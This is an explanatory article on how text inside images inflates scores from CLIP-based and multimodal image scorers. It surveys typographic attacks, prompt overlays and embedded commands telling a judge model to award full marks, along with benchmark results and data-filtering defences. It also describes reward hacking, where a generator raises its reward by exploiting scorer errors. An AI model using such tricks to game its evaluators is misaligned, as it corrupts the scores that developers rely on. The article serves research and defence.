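# How text inside images sways CLIP-based and vision-language image scorers

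## What are image scorers, and how can text in a picture mislead them?

An image scorer is a model that takes a picture, usually with the prompt used to generate it, and returns a number or a preference. The number estimates how well people would say the picture fits the prompt, or how much they would like it. Human raters are slow and expensive, so developers of text-to-image generators leave most of the rating to scorers.

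Suppose an image generator, given a prompt for two hot air balloons on a beach, draws the beach and only one balloon. A sound scorer should mark the picture down. If someone then prints the prompt across the sky and submits the picture again, the score may well go up, even though the second balloon is still missing. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) illustrate this problem with a similar prompt in *Fooling the LVLM Judges*. Their scorer, a language model that also accepts images, gave a balloon picture 3.5, then 4.1 after they wrote the prompt on it. A rise in score with no matching improvement in what the image depicts is called *score inflation*.

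How text in an image affects its score depends on how the scorer computes that score, and many scorers start with CLIP.

### CLIP

CLIP, short for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training, is a pair of neural networks from OpenAI. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained it on 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). One network, the image encoder, turns a picture into a vector, which is a list of a few hundred numbers. The other, the text encoder, turns text into a vector of the same length. Training makes the two vectors similar when the text belongs to the picture.

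The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the vectors. It equals the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of their lengths. Vectors that point the same way have a cosine of 1, and vectors at right angles have a cosine of 0.

Radford and colleagues first tried to train a network to produce the words of each caption, and found that it learned slowly. They settled on an easier task, which is to pick out which whole text goes with which image. Each training step takes a batch of N pairs and computes all N × N cosines between its images and its texts. N of those belong to real pairs and the rest to mismatches. For image i, with vector v_i and caption vector c_i, the loss is

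−log [ exp(k · cos(v_i, c_i)) / Σ_j exp(k · cos(v_i, c_j)) ]

where the sum runs over every caption in the batch and k is a multiplier that the model learns. A mirror-image loss does the same for each caption against all the images, and the training averages the two. This is *contrastive* training: a caption has to beat its rivals. With a batch of 32,768, every image comes with 32,767 wrong captions. The multiplier can grow as large as 100, and at that value a caption whose cosine is only 0.05 above a rival's gets about 148 times the rival's weight (e to the fifth power). Small gaps in cosine carry a lot of meaning in CLIP.

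CLIP's training loss falls whenever any property of the pixels helps to identify the right caption, whether or not that property relates to objects. Printed words that also appear in the caption are one such property. Radford and colleagues list optical character recognition (OCR), the transcription of text in images, among the tasks that CLIP learned without being explicitly trained for them.

### Scores computed from CLIP vectors

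The simplest CLIP-based scorer is CLIPScore. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, devised it to grade captions that a machine had written for a photograph. Developers of image generators use it the other way round, holding the text fixed and grading the picture. With c for the text vector and v for the image vector, the formula is

CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0)

Suppose the one-balloon picture has a cosine of 0.28 with its prompt. Its CLIPScore is 2.5 × 0.28 = 0.70. If the printed prompt raises the cosine to 0.34, the score becomes 0.85. Both cosines are invented but lie in the usual range. Hessel and colleagues generally saw values between roughly 0 and 0.4, never a negative one, and chose the factor 2.5 to stretch that range to roughly 0 to 1. Many papers leave the factor out. *Faster Diffusion* (2023) notes that some groups therefore report values around 0.3 and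 others around 0.75 for the same measurement.

In practice, the range is even narrower. *ReCAST* (2026), which trains generators against several scorers, reports that the lowest raw cosine across all its trained checkpoints was 0.26. It explains that CLIP's image and text vectors occupy separate regions, so their cosines fall in a narrow positive band. A missing balloon or a line of lettering can therefore move the score only slightly within that band.

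CLIPScore agreed with human ratings of photo captions better than the older metrics did. It does much worse at predicting which of two generated pictures a person will choose, so researchers tuned CLIP on human choices.

For *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) built a web app where people typed prompts, received two images and clicked on the better one. They trained PickScore on 583,747 such examples. They started from CLIP-H, a large version of CLIP, and kept its architecture, so the score is still a cosine times a learned multiplier. They changed only the training signal. For two images with scores s₁ and s₂, the predicted chance that the user picks the first is exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂)), and training adjusts the encoders until these chances fit the recorded clicks. PickScore reached 70.5% accuracy on held-out choices, compared with 60.8% for untuned CLIP-H and 56.8%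 for random guessing. Human experts reached 68.0%, though they had to guess the tastes of strangers without knowing their intentions.

*ReCAST* gives PickScore's multiplier as about 98.9, so a cosine lead of 0.01 gives a picture a 73% predicted chance of being preferred, and a lead of 0.03 gives it a 95% chance. Lettering that shifts the cosine by even that much can reverse a comparison.

HPSv2, the second version of the Human Preference Score, was trained the same way on different data. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Human Preference Score v2*, hired annotators rather than using volunteers, took images from nine generators as well as real photographs, and used ChatGPT to remove style words such as "artstation" from the user-written prompts. They collected 798,090 choices, tuned CLIP on 645,090 of them and kept the rest for testing. Kirstain and colleagues tuned their model in less than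 an hour on eight graphics processors. Such short training is unlikely to erase a response to printed words that CLIP learned from 400 million image-text pairs, unless the people choosing between images often and consistently rejected those containing text.

Like CLIP-based scorers, *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) takes an image and a prompt and returns a score, but it is built on BLIP, another model for images and text. Its training data consists of 136,892 comparisons collected from trained annotators. CLIP processes the image and the prompt separately and compares them only at the end, using cosine similarity. ImageReward extracts features from both, combines them through cross-attention (which uses the features of one input to weight those of the other), and passes the result to a small network that outputs a single number. That number has no fixed range and can be negative.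 With the same training set, the BLIP version predicted human preferences with 65.1% accuracy, compared with 63.0% for a CLIP version.

### Scorers built on multimodal language models

CLIP's text vectors capture word order poorly. For example, Lin, Pathak and colleagues note in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* that CLIP tends to confuse a horse eating grass with grass eating a horse. Because of such failures, developers have turned to language models that take images as input, which can be used to produce scores in several ways.

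Lin and colleagues put the prompt into a fixed question, "Does this figure show '{text}'? Please answer yes or no.", and take the probability that the model assigns to "Yes" as the score. They call it VQAScore, after visual question answering. The score varies continuously between 0 and 1, so it can show when a picture nearly fits the prompt. Their best model still uses CLIP, joining a pre-trained CLIP image encoder to a language model, as does the open model LLaVA-1.5, which they also tested.

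A checklist splits the prompt into smaller questions. For the balloons, these might be whether there is a hot air balloon, whether there are exactly two, and whether the setting is a beach. The one-balloon picture earns two out of three. *Arena-T2I Hard* (Ban, Xie and colleagues, 2026) added a rule that makes some questions depend on the answers to others. If the model finds no balloon, the scorer marks every question about the balloons' number or colour as failed without asking it. The benchmark has about 30 questions per prompt. Google's Gemini 3 Flash agreed with a human annotator on 93.0% of questions, and the open model Qwen3.5-27B agreed on 91.9%. A checklist limits the effect of one wrong answer. If lettering turns the "exactly two" answer into a yes, the balloon picture gains a third of the total score, but on a 30-question prompt the same mistake adds only about a thirtieth. A mistake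 on a question that others depend on, such as a yes for an absent object, can have a larger effect because the scorer then asks all the dependent questions too.

The most direct way to score an image is to ask a model in words to rate it. Hwang and colleagues told each model that it was "a strict and fair evaluator of AI-generated images", gave it the prompt and the picture, and had it return one number from 0.0 to 5.0 with no explanation. A variant shows the model two pictures and asks which is better. Models used this way are called *multimodal judges*, and every judge in their study gave higher scores on average to pictures with the prompt written in them. Because the single number covers quality, coherence and relevance, a higher score does not show which of these the text affected.

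In *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) replaced CLIP and BLIP with Qwen2-VL, an open multimodal model that they considered better at extracting useful features. Like the judges, HPSv3 uses a multimodal model, but it doesn't have the model answer anything. Instead, a small network converts the model's internal features into a score. Like PickScore, HPSv3 is trained on human comparisons, in this case 1.17 million of them. Because annotators often disagree, the network outputs a mean and a spread for each picture, and the predicted preference averages over the resulting range of scores.

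### What people use the scores for

The most visible use of image scorers is evaluation. Papers on new generators report average scores, and leaderboards use those scores to rank systems. An inflated score here makes the ranking wrong but does not change the generator.

Image scorers also filter training data, a use that is less visible than the others but has wider effects. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) notes that the two billion image-text pairs of LAION-2B, a public training set, passed through a filter based on OpenAI's CLIP. Wu and colleagues mention another filter, an aesthetic predictor that helped clean the training data for the image generator Stable Diffusion. It estimates how attractive a picture is from the CLIP image vector alone, without a prompt. Ma and colleagues also used an aesthetic predictor, keeping the top 10% of photographs in each category for HPSv3's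 training data. Through filtering, a scorer's biases can pass into the models trained on the data, including new scorers.

Selection means generating many candidates and keeping the one with the best score. In tests by Kirstain and colleagues, human raters preferred the images PickScore selected to those CLIP-H selected 71.3% of the time. *ReNO* (Eyring, Karthik and colleagues, 2024) goes further by adjusting the generator's starting random noise while leaving the generator unchanged. It takes up to 50 small steps, each in the direction that raises a weighted sum of the scores from four scorers.

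The last use is training, where the scorer is called a *reward model*. The generator produces pictures, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the generator's weights to make high-scoring pictures more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Xu and colleagues used a more direct method, passing the gradient of the ImageReward score back into the generator. In-image text matters more in training than in filtering, because a filter can only favour lettered pictures that already exist, while a generator in training can learn to draw the letters. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a generator raises its reward by exploiting the scorer's errors instead of making better images.

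In late 2026, researchers still use the CLIP-based scorers of 2021 to 2023 alongside multimodal ones, perhaps because the older scorers are small, fast and easy to compare with earlier papers. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026), from November, lists CLIP, PickScore and HPSv2 among the widely used reward models. *Disagreement-Aware Distribution Matching Distillation for Few-Step Diffusion Models* (2026), from the same month, evaluates its generators with PickScore, HPSv2, ImageReward and a CLIP-based aesthetic score. *ReCAST*, from September, trains on CLIPScore, HPSv2 and PickScore. In June, *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026) compared these three with other public scorers for building preference data for a model that fills in missing parts of images. Ban and colleagues trained generators on the multimodal scorer HPSv3 and on their own checklist, with PickScore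 as a further reward, and HPSv3 now has a successor, *HPSv3++* (2026). Because developers still train generators with CLIP-based scorers, a weakness in CLIP's 2021 training can still affect new generators.

### Four kinds of writing in a picture

*In-image text* is any legible or half-legible writing in an image's pixels. A scorer should reward text that the prompt calls for, such as "OPEN" on a bakery door. Text that the prompt did not call for can mislead the scorer, and it comes in four kinds that affect scorers in different ways.

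A *false label* names something the picture does not show, such as the word "balloon" on a photograph of a kite. A *typographic attack* adds text to a picture so that a model answers based on the words instead of what the picture shows. Hwang and colleagues tested a related method, adding a single keyword from the prompt that may or may not describe the picture.

The overlay in the balloon case is a *copied prompt*. Whoever adds it doesn't need to know what is wrong with the picture, because the prompt names everything the scorer will check for. Hwang and colleagues call this "instruction overlay", since prompts often begin with "Generate an image of". *Prompt overlay* is a clearer term, because the text contains no instructions for the scorer.

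A *mark of origin or authority*, such as a watermark, logo or signature, does not mention the content. Another example is the phrase "Reference Image", which Hwang and colleagues printed on pictures to suggest that they were the correct answer. Such a mark shares no words with the prompt, so word matching cannot raise the picture's score. The mark can help only if the scorer has learned to associate such marks with good or genuine pictures.

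An *embedded command* is text in the picture that instructs the model reading it, for instance to award full marks. Scorers differ most in how they respond to this kind of text. A multimodal judge receives the evaluator's instructions as text and the command as part of the picture, but a single language model processes both, so it may follow the command instead of the instructions. CLIPScore and PickScore can't follow commands and process them like any other lettering. Because the command's words have nothing to do with balloons, it should lower the picture's cosine similarity with the prompt, if it has any effect.

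## How strongly does written text sway CLIP and the models built on it?

Researchers have studied false labels for longer than other kinds of in-image text. They usually add a wrong word to a picture and count how often the model names the word instead of the object. The counts differ widely between models, and the models tested include the type of encoder that PickScore and HPSv2 were built on. However, the counts only measure how often the answer changes, which can happen without any score rising much.

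### The labelled apple

Two months after announcing CLIP, OpenAI published *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021), which found single units in CLIP's image encoder that respond both to a thing and to its written name. One responds to spiders, drawings of Spider-Man and the word "spider". To test whether handwriting alone could change the model's answer, the researchers put wrong labels on common items. The news site The Decoder showed the best-known result, in which CLIP classified an apple as an iPod because of a handwritten note reading "iPod". OpenAI's accompanying post, *Multimodal neurons*, called such manipulations "typographic attacks" and pointed out that they need only pen and paper.

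To measure how often such attacks work, Goh and colleagues printed text at the same eight places on each of 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. They counted an attack as successful when the target class became CLIP's top answer. With "trash" printed on them, 95.4% of the photographs were classified as "waste container", although the letters changed only 7.6% of the pixels. "Shark" produced "great white shark" for 62.2% of the photographs, "meow" produced "Siamese cat" for 46.5%, and "$$$" produced "piggy bank" for 36.4%. Neither "meow" nor "$$$" names its target class, so CLIP is doing more than matching the spelling of a label.

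An arbitrary word would probably achieve lower rates, because the researchers chose these texts by looking for units that respond strongly to writing and searching the class names for effective ones. The rates also come from a classifier trained on the image encoder's features, without the text encoder, so the lettering had changed CLIP's representation of the image before any comparison with a caption.

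*Reading Isn't Believing* (Noever and Miller Noever, 2021) varied the wording and spelling of labels on objects. CLIP classified an apple labelled "bee" as a bee with more than 98% confidence. It did the same with an apple labelled "beetle", although "beetle" was not among the available answers. Changing "Granny" to "Grannie" made CLIP classify by the object's appearance again, but misspelled labels on a golf ball still misled it.

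Size seemed to matter too. A small "bike" on a photograph of a Model T car lowered CLIP's confidence but did not change its answer, while a larger "mountain bike" or "oxcart" did. The words changed along with the size, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. A crossword gives clearer evidence, since "meat loaf" had to be larger to become CLIP's answer on a grid full of other words than on an empty one. In another example, black letters changed the answer but red ones did not. Each test used only one or a few pictures, so the results show that these effects can occur but not how often they do.

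### Covering the word

*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test. It contains 1,162 photographs of objects, each next to a sticky note with an unrelated English word handwritten on it. In the paper's example, a clock stands beside a note that reads "taxi". Nine people took the photographs indoors and outdoors with nine different smartphones, and the set covers 660 object labels and 206 words.

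Each photograph also has two edited versions. In one, a patch the colour of the note covers the word. In the other, the researchers put the word back digitally, in a standard computer font and the colour of the original ink.

CLIP and similar encoders then choose between two labels, here "clock" and "taxi". The researchers compute a vector for the picture and one for each label, averaging each label's vectors over phrasings such as "a photo of a clock" and "a drawing of a clock". The label whose vector has the higher cosine similarity to the picture's vector is the encoder's answer. An encoder that scores below 50%, the accuracy of random guessing, picks the written word more often than the object.

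The covered version isolates the effect of the text because the object, the light, the note and the two possible answers stay the same. If an encoder chooses "clock" with the word covered and "taxi" with the word visible, the word caused the mistake. Without the covered version, the mistake might come from a bad photograph or an unusual clock. Most encoders get 97% or more of the covered photographs right. This is an easy task because the alternative is an unrelated word, but it means that the text usually has to overcome a clear preference for the correct answer.

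The test is artificial in that its caption options don't include the most accurate one, "a clock beside a note that reads taxi".

### Results for CLIP and its relatives

Across 99 encoders, accuracy fell by an average of 26 percentage points when the handwritten word was visible, and by 36 points with the digital one. The handwriting average includes 13 encoders from small training runs whose accuracy hardly changed. These recognised only 73% to 91% of the objects even with the word covered, and had probably never learned to recognise written words. Leaving them out raises the average fall for handwriting to about 30 points.

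The table shows accuracy in per cent for some of the encoders and four multimodal language models given a similar test. "ViT" stands for vision transformer, a network that cuts the picture into square patches. The letter after it indicates the network's size, and the number is the patch width in pixels.

| Model | Word covered | Handwritten word | Digital word |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP, ViT-B/32 | 96.5 | 60.8 | 33.6 |
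| OpenAI CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 99.1 | 40.1 | 26.6 |
| CLIP ViT-H/14, trained on LAION-2B | 99.2 | 63.0 | 47.6 |
| SigLIP, ViT-B/16 | 99.2 | 81.4 | 75.5 |
| LLaVA 1.6, 7B | 97.5 | 58.4 | 61.5 |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34B | 99.0 | 84.9 | 85.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3 | 91.1 | 90.3 |
| GPT-4o | 99.5 | 96.8 | 94.6 |

OpenAI's original encoders did worst. With the word visible, ViT-L/14 went by the note in about six photographs out of ten.

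PickScore and HPSv2 were fine-tuned from a CLIP model with a ViT-H/14 image encoder. Westerhoff and colleagues tested three untuned encoders of this type, trained on different data, and measured accuracies of 62.3%, 63.0% and 66.6% with the handwritten word visible. They did not test the tuned scorers, so these figures describe only the scorers' likely starting point. The three encoders did better than OpenAI's ViT-L/14, but the handwritten word still led each of them to the wrong answer more than a third of the time.

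The digital words are the most relevant to image scoring, since anyone who adds a prompt to a generated picture will normally type it. They were also a stronger attack than handwriting on encoders that got more than 90% of the covered photographs right. Handwriting misled the average encoder in this group on 359 photographs, while the digital word misled it on 341 of those and 154 others.

Westerhoff and colleagues also found that accuracy fell as the note took up more of the picture, which supports the size effect that Noever and Miller Noever saw in single examples. An encoder's parameter count made no clear difference. Smaller patches generally went with more mistakes, perhaps because they make the letters easier to read. OpenAI's ViT-B encoder, for example, scored 60.8% with 32-pixel patches and 39.7% with 16-pixel ones.

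SigLIP, a later design, is trained to judge whether each image-text pair matches on its own, rather than to pick the matching caption from several. It lost only 18 points, but it was also trained on different data. In a comparison meant to hold the data fixed, SigLIP encoders averaged 75.8% and CLIP encoders 69.0%. This is weak evidence that the design itself protects against text, because the averages come from just two pairs of models, and SigLIP led by one point in the smaller pair and by more than twelve in the larger.

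### What the training data contributes

Westerhoff and colleagues compared ten training sets for one encoder, ViT-B/16, and found accuracies from 68.4% to 91.8% with the handwritten word visible. They conclude that the choice of data matters a great deal, but the ranking is hard to interpret because the training runs also differ in length. Judging by their names, the runs near the top each processed about one billion image-text pairs, while two of those near the bottom processed 13 and 34 billion. Longer training gives an encoder more opportunity to learn to read. With the public DataComp collection, the same type of encoder scored 80.1% after a short run on the large set and 68.4% after a long run on the extra-large set.

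Comparing runs of equal length is fairer, and CommonPool, the unfiltered collection behind DataComp, makes this possible at two scales. The figures below are again accuracy in per cent with the handwritten word visible. The columns use different encoders, so figures are comparable only within a column.

| Filter applied to CommonPool | ViT-B/16, about 1 billion pairs | ViT-L/14, about 13 billion pairs |
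|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7 | 74.7 |
| LAION-style filter | 79.2 | 74.9 |
| High cosine under OpenAI's CLIP | 71.2 | 57.6 |

The CLIP filter lowered scores by 17 to 18 points in both columns, while accuracy on the covered photographs stayed almost the same. The filter keeps image-text pairs that OpenAI's ViT-L/14 gives a high cosine similarity, and this same encoder followed the note in six out of ten photographs. Westerhoff and colleagues suggest that filtering passes the weakness on, plausibly because pictures with their own captions printed on them score high under such a filter. The comparison is still confounded, because a filter leaves fewer pairs and the encoder therefore sees each one more often in a run of equal length. The LAION-style filter lowered scores by over nine points in the short runs and not at all in the long ones, so filtering does not always have the same effect.

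### Multimodal language models

For models that produce text, Westerhoff and colleagues used a multiple-choice question instead of cosine similarities. They asked what entity the image depicts, offered the object and the written word as options (a) and (b), and told the model to reply with only the letter. They varied which option came first.

When text was added to the images, the accuracy of LLaVA 1.6 fell from 97.5% to 58.4% in the 7-billion-parameter version and from 99.0% to 84.9% in the 34-billion-parameter version. Both use the same OpenAI encoder, a ViT-L/14 for larger images, which scored only 33.9% in the cosine test. So the encoder's output still contains enough information for a language model to identify the object, even when the written word has a higher cosine similarity to the image.

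Westerhoff and colleagues attribute the improvement to larger language models, and GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, which are presumably much larger, did best. GPT-4o lost 2.7 points, or about 31 photographs, and Claude Sonnet 4 lost 8.2 points, or about 95. But scores do not rise steadily with size. LLaVA with 13 billion parameters scored 58.0%, no better than the 7-billion version, and the 34-billion version uses a language model from a different family, so size may not explain its jump. Google's Gemma 3 scored 58.1% at 4 billion parameters, 52.0% at 12 billion and 81.7% at 27 billion. Llama 3.2 Vision, with 90 billion, scored only 71.0%.

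Westerhoff and colleagues tested whether a more robust image encoder would protect LLaVA-1.5, one of the models that Lin and colleagues used for VQAScore. On its own, the new encoder loses 25 points of accuracy to text in images, compared with 65 for the original. But the LLaVA model trained with it still fell by 44 points, from 89.7% to 45.5%, while the original model fell by 42, from 97.2% to 54.7%. The researchers tested only one small model and did not adjust the training settings for the new encoder, so the experiment can't rule out a benefit. It does suggest that developers can't remove the problem just by swapping the encoder. Adding the warning "Do not get fooled by typographic attacks" to the question left the results largely unchanged.

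The newest model in the benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4, dates from May 2025. *QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, August 2026) reports further tests, but also on models from 2025. Neither study covers models from late 2026, which may well do better.

Lu and colleagues provide evidence about what makes the text effective. They used 600 picture-question pairs from three collections of typographic attacks, including SCAM. Two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-8B, averaged 88.9% accuracy on the clean pictures and 57.1% on the attacked ones. Changing how the text looked, by blurring, fading, rotating or shrinking it or using another font, raised accuracy only to 64.6%. Changing or removing its meaning, for example by scrambling the characters or substituting a vaguer word, raised it to 86.6%.

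That second figure includes cases where they deleted the text, which would help whatever the cause of the errors. Lu and colleagues avoided this problem in a further test on 1,810 pairs, where they replaced the misleading text with words unrelated to the question or the picture. Accuracy came close to the level for clean images, so legible text did little harm unless it offered an answer to the question. A prompt copied into an image misleads a judge model in much the same way.

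### A flipped label is not an inflated score

The cosine test in *SCAM* records which of two cosines is larger, but a CLIP-based scorer uses only the cosine with the prompt. Suppose someone submits the picture of the clock and its note for the prompt "a taxi", and two encoders agree on the picture when the word is covered. The cosines in this example are invented.

| | Cosine with "a clock" | Cosine with "a taxi" | Answer |
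|---|---|---|---|
| Word covered, both encoders | 0.27 | 0.17 | clock |
| Word visible, encoder A | 0.26 | 0.25 | clock |
| Word visible, encoder B | 0.18 | 0.19 | taxi |

Encoder A passes the test, but the picture's cosine with "a taxi" has risen by 0.08, which raises its CLIPScore from 0.425 to 0.625 even though the picture contains no taxi. Encoder B fails the test, although its cosine with "a taxi" has risen by only 0.02, because the lettering mainly weakened the match with the clock.

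In general, let g be the object's lead over the word while the note is covered. Let r be the rise in the cosine with the word once it is visible, and f the fall in the cosine with the object. The label flips when

r + f > g

For encoder A, r + f is 0.08 + 0.01 = 0.09, just short of the lead of 0.10. For encoder B, it is 0.02 + 0.09 = 0.11, which exceeds it. The stray word inflates the score for the prompt "a taxi" by r alone, so a flip shows that r and f together exceeded the lead, but not how much of the change was a rise. If the prompt had been "a clock", the word would have lowered the score by f.

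A high flip rate is still a warning about a scorer built on the same encoder, because it shows that lettering moves the image vector a long way relative to the two texts. A low flip rate is weaker reassurance, as encoder A illustrates. The printed text also differs, since the word on a SCAM note is entirely false, while a copied prompt is usually true of part of the picture. The one-balloon picture already matches the beach and one of the balloons, so its cosine starts fairly high, and the flip rates can't show how much further the printed prompt would raise it.

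*Not What You Asked For* (Iranmanesh and Liu, 2026) comes closer to measuring a score, in an experiment with a simulated household robot. The researchers added CLIP to the robot's software, and the robot treated an item as its target if the item's cosine similarity with the requested object passed 0.28. Without any attack, wrong objects scored between 0.17 and 0.25 and the right one between 0.28 and 0.30. The researchers then placed a sticker with the requested object's name near the robot's expected path, and the robot picked up the wrong thing in 40 of 59 trials. It took the sticker in 37 of them and a knife in front of a partly hidden sticker in the other three.

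This set-up has no competing label. To pass the threshold, the printed name had to raise the cosine to a level that otherwise only the real object reached, at least 0.03 above the highest-scoring wrong object. If two pictures had equal PickScore cosines, raising one by that amount would nearly decide the comparison in its favor. This comparison with PickScore is rough because the encoders differ and a sticker seen up close is mostly lettering. Iranmanesh and Liu also argue that the stickers scored about as high as the real objects, but they do not list the stickers' cosines.

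For multimodal judges, a two-way choice test like SCAM misses even more. GPT-4o's 96.8% shows that it can usually distinguish an object from the word beside it. But a judge that scores images out of five can detect that a balloon is missing and still add half a point because the prompt is written in the sky, and the test would not reveal this.

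## Why does CLIP match printed words, and can it be made to stop?

Web captions often repeat the words printed in an image, so those words help CLIP find the right caption during training. Researchers have tried to weaken CLIP's response to printed text by changing the training data and altering trained models. Both approaches prevent many of the mistakes that typographic attacks cause, but nearly all the evidence comes from classification, not scoring.

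### Captions that repeat the text in the picture

*Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* ran text-spotting software on 1.985 billion images from LAION-2B and compared the words it found with each image's caption. The software found text in 54.6% of the images. In about 61% of those, or a third of the whole collection, at least one word of the caption also appeared in the image. The paper calls such captions "parrot captions". About 15% of all caption words exactly match a word in the image, or about 30% if near matches are included to allow for letters the software misread.

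In *T-MARS*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2023) sorted 500 LAION image-caption pairs by hand and found a similar result. In 46.7%, the image matched the caption and contained no text. In 9.8%, it matched but also carried unrelated text, such as a website's name. In 19.1%, both the objects and the text matched the caption, as with a wine bottle labelled "vintage" and captioned "vintage wine". In 20.7%, only the text matched, and many of these images were book covers. In the remaining 3.7%, the image had nothing in common with the caption.

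So for a fifth of the sample, a model can find the right caption only by reading the text in the image. A book title is also an unusually good clue in contrastive training, because probably only one caption in a batch of 32,768 contains a given title, while many may mention a beach.

*Parrot Captions* measured how much the text adds to the cosine by replacing each text area with a fill based on the surrounding pixels, then scoring the resulting images with OpenAI's ViT-B/32.

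| Version of the images that contain text | Mean cosine with the caption |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.336 |
| All text painted out | 0.297 |
| Random areas painted out instead | 0.326 |
| Only the words shared with the caption painted out | 0.299 |

Painting over any part of a picture destroys some information, so random areas, shaped like the text in other images, were painted over as a control. They account for about a quarter of the total drop of 0.038 in the cosine, leaving roughly 0.029 for the text. Removing only the words shared with the caption lowered the cosine almost as much as removing all the text, so the match with the caption matters much more than the presence of lettering.

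The control is imperfect because words often sit on the object that the caption describes, such as a bottle or a book, while a random area may cover only background. Some of the 0.029 may therefore come from damage to the object. The average also hides pairs whose cosine rose when the text was removed, because the text had nothing to do with the caption. The researchers give a watermark and the name "EMILY" on a bag as examples.

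### What a model learns from these captions

The removal test shows that CLIP uses the text in images, but not that it learned to do so from parrot captions. To test this, the researchers trained new models with the same settings on different subsets of LAION-2B. ViT-B models trained on 12 million pairs correctly classified 31.4% of ImageNet photographs when the pairs were sampled at random, 37.0% when no training image contained text, and 12.9% when every training image did.

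Most of the harm came from text in the images that repeated the captions. In a smaller experiment with 3 million pairs and ResNet-50, an older type of image network, training on a random sample gave 20.4% accuracy. Accuracy was 19.3% when every image contained text but no caption repeated it, and 1.2% when every image contained all the words of its caption. Models trained on images containing text were the best at matching a word printed on a blank background to the same word as text, but they had learned little about what objects look like.

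The researchers also sorted pairs into groups by how much their cosine similarity under OpenAI's CLIP fell when the text in the image was painted out. They then trained a ResNet-50 on 3 million pairs from each group.

| Effect of painting out the text on the pair's cosine | Mean cosine of the original pairs | ImageNet accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | 0.319 | 18.1% |
| Stays the same or falls | 0.339 | 12.6% |
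| Falls by at least 0.1 | 0.351 | 4.1% |
| Falls by at least 0.2 | 0.360 | 1.7% |
| Falls by at least 0.3 | 0.376 | 0.9% |

Going down the table, CLIP rates the training pairs as better and better matches, and the models trained on them get worse.

Training on images that contain text can help a model read. The researchers repeated the comparison with BLIP, the type of model ImageReward is built on. In a test that requires reading, BLIP models trained only on images containing text answered 19.1% of questions correctly, compared with 13.7% for models trained on images without text. On general questions about pictures, the models trained on images containing text did worse, scoring 68.9% compared with 71.2%.

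### How CLIP selects the data for later CLIPs

The CLIP filter behind LAION-2B discarded image-text pairs with a cosine below 0.28. In an invented example, a book cover's artwork has a cosine of 0.25 with its caption, and the printed title raises it to 0.30. The filter keeps the cover but discards a beach photograph with a cosine of 0.27, even if the photograph's caption describes it well. Other groups then train new CLIP models on the remaining pairs, and use those models to filter more data or tune them into scorers.

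There is some evidence that the CLIP filter favours captions that repeat the text in the image. *Parrot Captions* compared LAION-2B with CC12M, a set of web images selected by rules rather than by CLIP. Among images that contain text, 28% of caption words also appear in the image in LAION-2B, compared with 16% in CC12M. The two datasets' selection methods differ in other ways too, so the filter may not explain the whole gap.

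The mean cosine between a word printed on a blank background and the same word as text is 0.317 in OpenAI's CLIP and 0.368 in a model trained on LAION-2B. Cosines from separately trained models are not strictly comparable, but the difference is consistent with the SCAM tests, in which CLIP-filtered training data lowered accuracy under attack by 17 to 18 points.

Ordinary web captions are enough to teach CLIP to match printed words, though filtering the training data with CLIP probably strengthens the effect. OpenAI's first CLIP model already matched printed words, and OpenAI had no earlier CLIP to filter its training data with. A model trained on 1.28 billion unfiltered pairs from DataComp reached a cosine of 0.338 in the same printed-word test, higher than OpenAI's model. Developers who stopped filtering with CLIP would still get a model that matches printed words.

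### Taking text out of the training data

The most direct remedy is to drop every image that contains text from the training data. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Less is More*, tried this at Apple with 1.1 billion image-text pairs, about 40% of which had text in the image. They trained four ViT-B/16 models for the same number of steps, or about 11 billion pairs each, counting repeats. For the attack test, they printed a wrong class name on each of the 50,000 ImageNet evaluation photographs, choosing a class that CLIP tends to confuse with the right one.

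| Training data | Ordinary ImageNet | ImageNet with a wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| All 1.1 billion pairs | 68.7% | 35.7% |
| Random 0.7 billion pairs | 68.2% | 35.7% |
| 0.7 billion pairs without text in the image | 70.8% | 68.8% |
| All 1.1 billion pairs, with text blurred | 68.3% | 45.8% |

The model trained on images without text lost only two points when shown the wrong labels, while the model trained on everything lost 33. The model trained without text was also slightly better on ordinary photographs. Blurring the text helped much less, perhaps because a blurred word keeps a recognisable length and position, though Cao and colleagues don't test this.

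The filtering also protected a larger model, ViT-L/14, whose accuracy under attack rose from 41.5% to 74.6%. Its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet rose only 0.3 points, compared with 2.1 for the smaller model, so larger models may benefit less from the filtering in everyday use. The main drawback is that the filtered model may be unable to read. Cao and colleagues accept this and recommend separate OCR software for tasks that involve text.

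*Parrot Captions* trained a similar model on 107 million LAION pairs without detected text. Its cosine similarity for printed words was 0.163, about half that of OpenAI's CLIP, but its ImageNet accuracy was 52.6%, compared with 63.3% for OpenAI's model. The accuracy gap is weak evidence of how much removing text lowers accuracy, because the model had about a quarter as many training pairs as OpenAI's. The experiment at Apple is a better guide because it kept the training length fixed.

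T-MARS (Text-Masking and Re-Scoring) discards fewer useful pictures. It locates the text in each image, without reading it, and covers that area with the average colour of the surrounding pixels. It then uses an existing CLIP model to compute the cosine similarity between the covered image and the original caption, and drops the half of the pairs with the lowest scores. Training uses the original images from the remaining pairs, with their text visible.

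A book cover usually fails this test because little of its caption matches the image without the title, while a labelled wine bottle can pass. Among the 500 hand-sorted pairs, T-MARS removed 95 of the 103 in which only the text matched the caption and kept 46 of the 96 in which both text and objects matched. It also removed 76 of the 234 pairs whose images matched the caption without any text.

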